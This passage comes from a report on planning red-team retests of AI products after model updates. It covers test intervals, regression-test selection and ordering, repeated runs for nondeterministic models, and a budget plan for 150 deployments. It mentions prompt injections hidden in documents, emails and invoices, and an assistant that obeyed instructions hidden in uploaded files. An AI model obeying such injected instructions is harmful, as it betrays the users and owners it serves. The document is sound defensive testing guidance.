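The formula assumes that every test finds every flaw. If each test has a chance d of finding a flaw, some flaws survive one or more tests, and the average flaw lasts T × (1/d − 1/2) years. The best interval becomes:

T = √(c / (μℓ × (1/d − 1/2)))

Weak tests need repeating more often. With a d of 0.5 and a $10,000 test, the interval between tests is three and a half months instead of six.

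That holds only if a second test has a fresh chance of finding what the first one missed. Suppose instead that the tests always find half of the new flaws and can never find the other half. Only the first half matters for the timing, so μ falls to 0.25 and the best interval rises to eight and a half months. In both cases, the first test after new flaws appear finds half of them, but the team should test more often than the formula suggests in the first case and less often in the second.

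The formula also assumes that the owner repairs each flaw immediately. In the example, a three-month delay would cost another $20,000 a year, as much as the company spends on testing the product at the best interval. The delay wouldn't change the best interval, because testing earlier doesn't speed up the repair.

Finally, flaws may not arrive at a steady rate. If half of them come with changes that immediately trigger a test, scheduled tests need to catch only the other half, and the interval between them again rises to eight and a half months. A new base model is harder to allow for, because it can introduce a year's worth of flaws into many products at once.

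### Choosing which old tests to rerun

Software developers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work. *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2010) reviews decades of research on how to look for regressions without rerunning every test.

Regression test selection picks the old tests that a change could affect. One tool, TestTube, records which parts of a program each test uses, then selects every test that runs a changed function. Researchers call a selection method "safe" if it includes every old test that could reveal a fault caused by the change. Some methods are unsafe because they check new and modified lines of code but not deleted ones. A red team would make the same mistake if it re-tested a product after its owner added a filter but not after the owner removed one.

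Another method is to draw a "firewall" around the changed parts of a program and the parts directly connected to them, and retest everything inside. This suits a change to a shared tool. If the company replaces the document reader that 31 of its internal tools use, the team can rerun every attack involving documents on those 31 and skip the other tools.

Selection doesn't help with a new base model, because every attack passes through the model and a safe method would select them all. In *A History-Based Test Prioritization Technique for Regression Testing in Resource Constrained Environments*, Kim and Porter object more broadly that safe selection ignores how little time and money developers often have. They propose using the history of past tests to decide which to run first.

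Putting tests in order is called prioritisation. A good order finds faults early, so that the team has learned as much as possible if it has to stop halfway. The usual measure is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD:

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ)/(n × m) + 1/(2n)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number of faults, and TF₁ is the position, in the test order, of the first test that reveals fault 1. Yoo and Harman give an example, originally from Elbaum and colleagues, with five tests and ten faults.

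| Test | Faults it reveals |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 5 |
| B | 1, 5, 6, 7 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| D | 5 |
| E | 8, 9, 10 |

If the team runs the tests in alphabetical order, A reveals two faults, B two more, C three more and E the last three. The positions at which the faults are found add up to 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 30, so APFD is 1 − 30/50 + 1/10, or 50%. If the team runs C first and then E, it finds all ten faults in two tests, the positions add up to 13, and APFD is 84%. Both orders find every fault, so the difference in APFD reflects only how early they find them.

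The team can't calculate APFD in advance, because it would have to know which tests reveal which faults. It needs a substitute it can measure beforehand, such as how much of the program each test runs. Rothermel and colleagues compared several substitutes on a standard set of small programs, and all of them produced better orders than both a random order and the original one. The best on average estimated each test's ability to catch small faults that the researchers had planted, and counted only faults that earlier tests had missed. It reached an APFD of 74.5%, compared with 88.5% for a perfect order. No substitute was best for every program. Elbaum and colleagues extended the experiments to more programs and found that information about whole functions gave worse orders than information about single statements.

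Do and Rothermel noticed that developers often run tests in the order they wrote them, which leaves the newest until last, although the newest are more likely to find faults. A random order sometimes did better. A red team that adds new attacks to the end of one long file should probably run the file from the bottom up. It should also run the attacks that could do the most damage early, since APFD gives a leaked recipe the same weight as a leaked payroll.

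### Tests that give different answers each time

In those experiments, a test that found a fault would find it again on the next run, but an AI product may fail a test on Monday and pass it on Tuesday with nothing changed. Muse and colleagues point out that a new version can be better overall and still get some cases wrong that the old one got right. A red team therefore can't conclude from one failure that an update made the product worse, or from a better average that the update is safe.

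*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) used six benchmarks to test whether the old and new models' confidence in their answers could predict which cases an update would break. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and easier maths, while comparisons between the two models worked better for harder maths and code. No predictor worked everywhere. The benchmarks did not involve attacks, so a red team has even less reason to rerun only the cases where the new model seems unsure.

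Repeating each test is more reliable. RAMPART, the Microsoft tool that turns a red team's findings into automatic tests, lets engineers set a rule such as "safe in at least 80 percent of runs". According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), the product's own engineers write the tests and treat a failure like any other bug. They can add a test in the same update that gives an agent a new tool. RAMPART's most developed tests are for prompt injections hidden in documents, emails and other material that an agent reads, so a team worried about bad medical advice would have to build more of its own tests.

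How well an 80% rule works depends on the number of runs. Suppose an update reduces the rate at which an agent resists an attack from 90% to 70%.

| Runs of the test | Chance the old agent passes | Chance the worse agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 53% |
| 20 | 96% | 24% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 2% |

The worse agent is more likely to pass than fail with five runs, but with 100 the rule is hardly ever wrong. An 80% standard would still be far too low for a payment agent, because an attacker who succeeds one time in five will try again. Rare failures need many more runs. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to confirm that a flaw that showed up one time in 100 is fixed.

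The team can also look at groups of similar tests. If 50 attacks that hide instructions in invoices succeeded five times before an update and 15 times after it, something has probably changed, even though no single attack's result proves it. Muse and colleagues automate this in a tool called CASPER. It first groups tests that resemble each other and mostly pass or mostly fail together. After an update, it runs a few tests from each group, checks the logs for signs of trouble and ranks the groups by how likely their results are to have got worse.

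CASPER found the worse groups earlier than a random order did, whatever the testing budget. But random order is a weak baseline, and Muse and colleagues tried the tool only on AI systems that repair software. Applying it to attacks would require different warning signs.

### One update, 150 deployments

Suppose the provider of the company's main base model replaces it, and 150 deployments move to the new version on the same day. Ten are in the high tier, 40 in the medium tier and 100 in the low tier. Deep tests for the high tier, standard tests for the medium tier and light tests for the low tier would take 1,000 person-days, but the team has only 80 to spare.

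The company should have tried to avoid this. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends "pinning" the model, which means staying on one version where the provider allows it, so that the company chooses when to switch. With a month's notice, the company could switch the low-tier tools first and the payment agent last, but without any, the team has to find the worst problems quickly.

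The team can begin with the saved attacks. If each product has ten and the software runs each one 20 times, that makes 1,500 tests and 30,000 runs. If the products resist each attack 90% of the time, about 65 tests would fail the 80% rule by chance. Rerunning those tests would leave about three false alarms. But it would also miss more real declines, because a product whose resistance had fallen to 70% would fail both times only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for a single test.

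Saved attacks could miss a decline like Gemma 3's, so experts also need to try new ones. If the 150 products use four harnesses, the experts can test the shared parts once by choosing one high-tier product for each harness.

| Work | Products | Expert days |
|---|---|---|
| Check the alerts from the saved attacks | 150 | 5 |
| Standard tests with fresh attacks, one product per harness | 4 | 40 |
| Light tests of the other high-tier products | 6 | 12 |
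| Light tests of products drawn at random from the medium and low tiers | 10 | 20 |
| Total | | 77 |

This uses nearly all of the team's spare time for the year, so a second update would displace planned work. But the four products that represent the harnesses are due for deep engagements this year anyway. If the team hasn't done those yet, it can start them in the week of the update, and the 40 days in the table are no longer extra work.

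The plan leaves some risk because light tests can't replace the deep tests that expired when the model changed. The team should mark the other six high-tier products as overdue, and their owners should lower spending limits or require a person's approval until the team returns. If fresh attacks on one of the four representatives work much more often than they did on the old model, the company should go back to the old model if it can. Otherwise, it should assume that every product on the same harness has the problem until a test shows otherwise.

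Old findings can also go out of date, and owners may then relax too early. Suppose an assistant obeyed instructions hidden in uploaded files, so its owner switched uploads off. After a model update, the old attack no longer works. The owner should still keep uploads off until a tester has written new hidden instructions for the updated model and found that it doesn't obey them.
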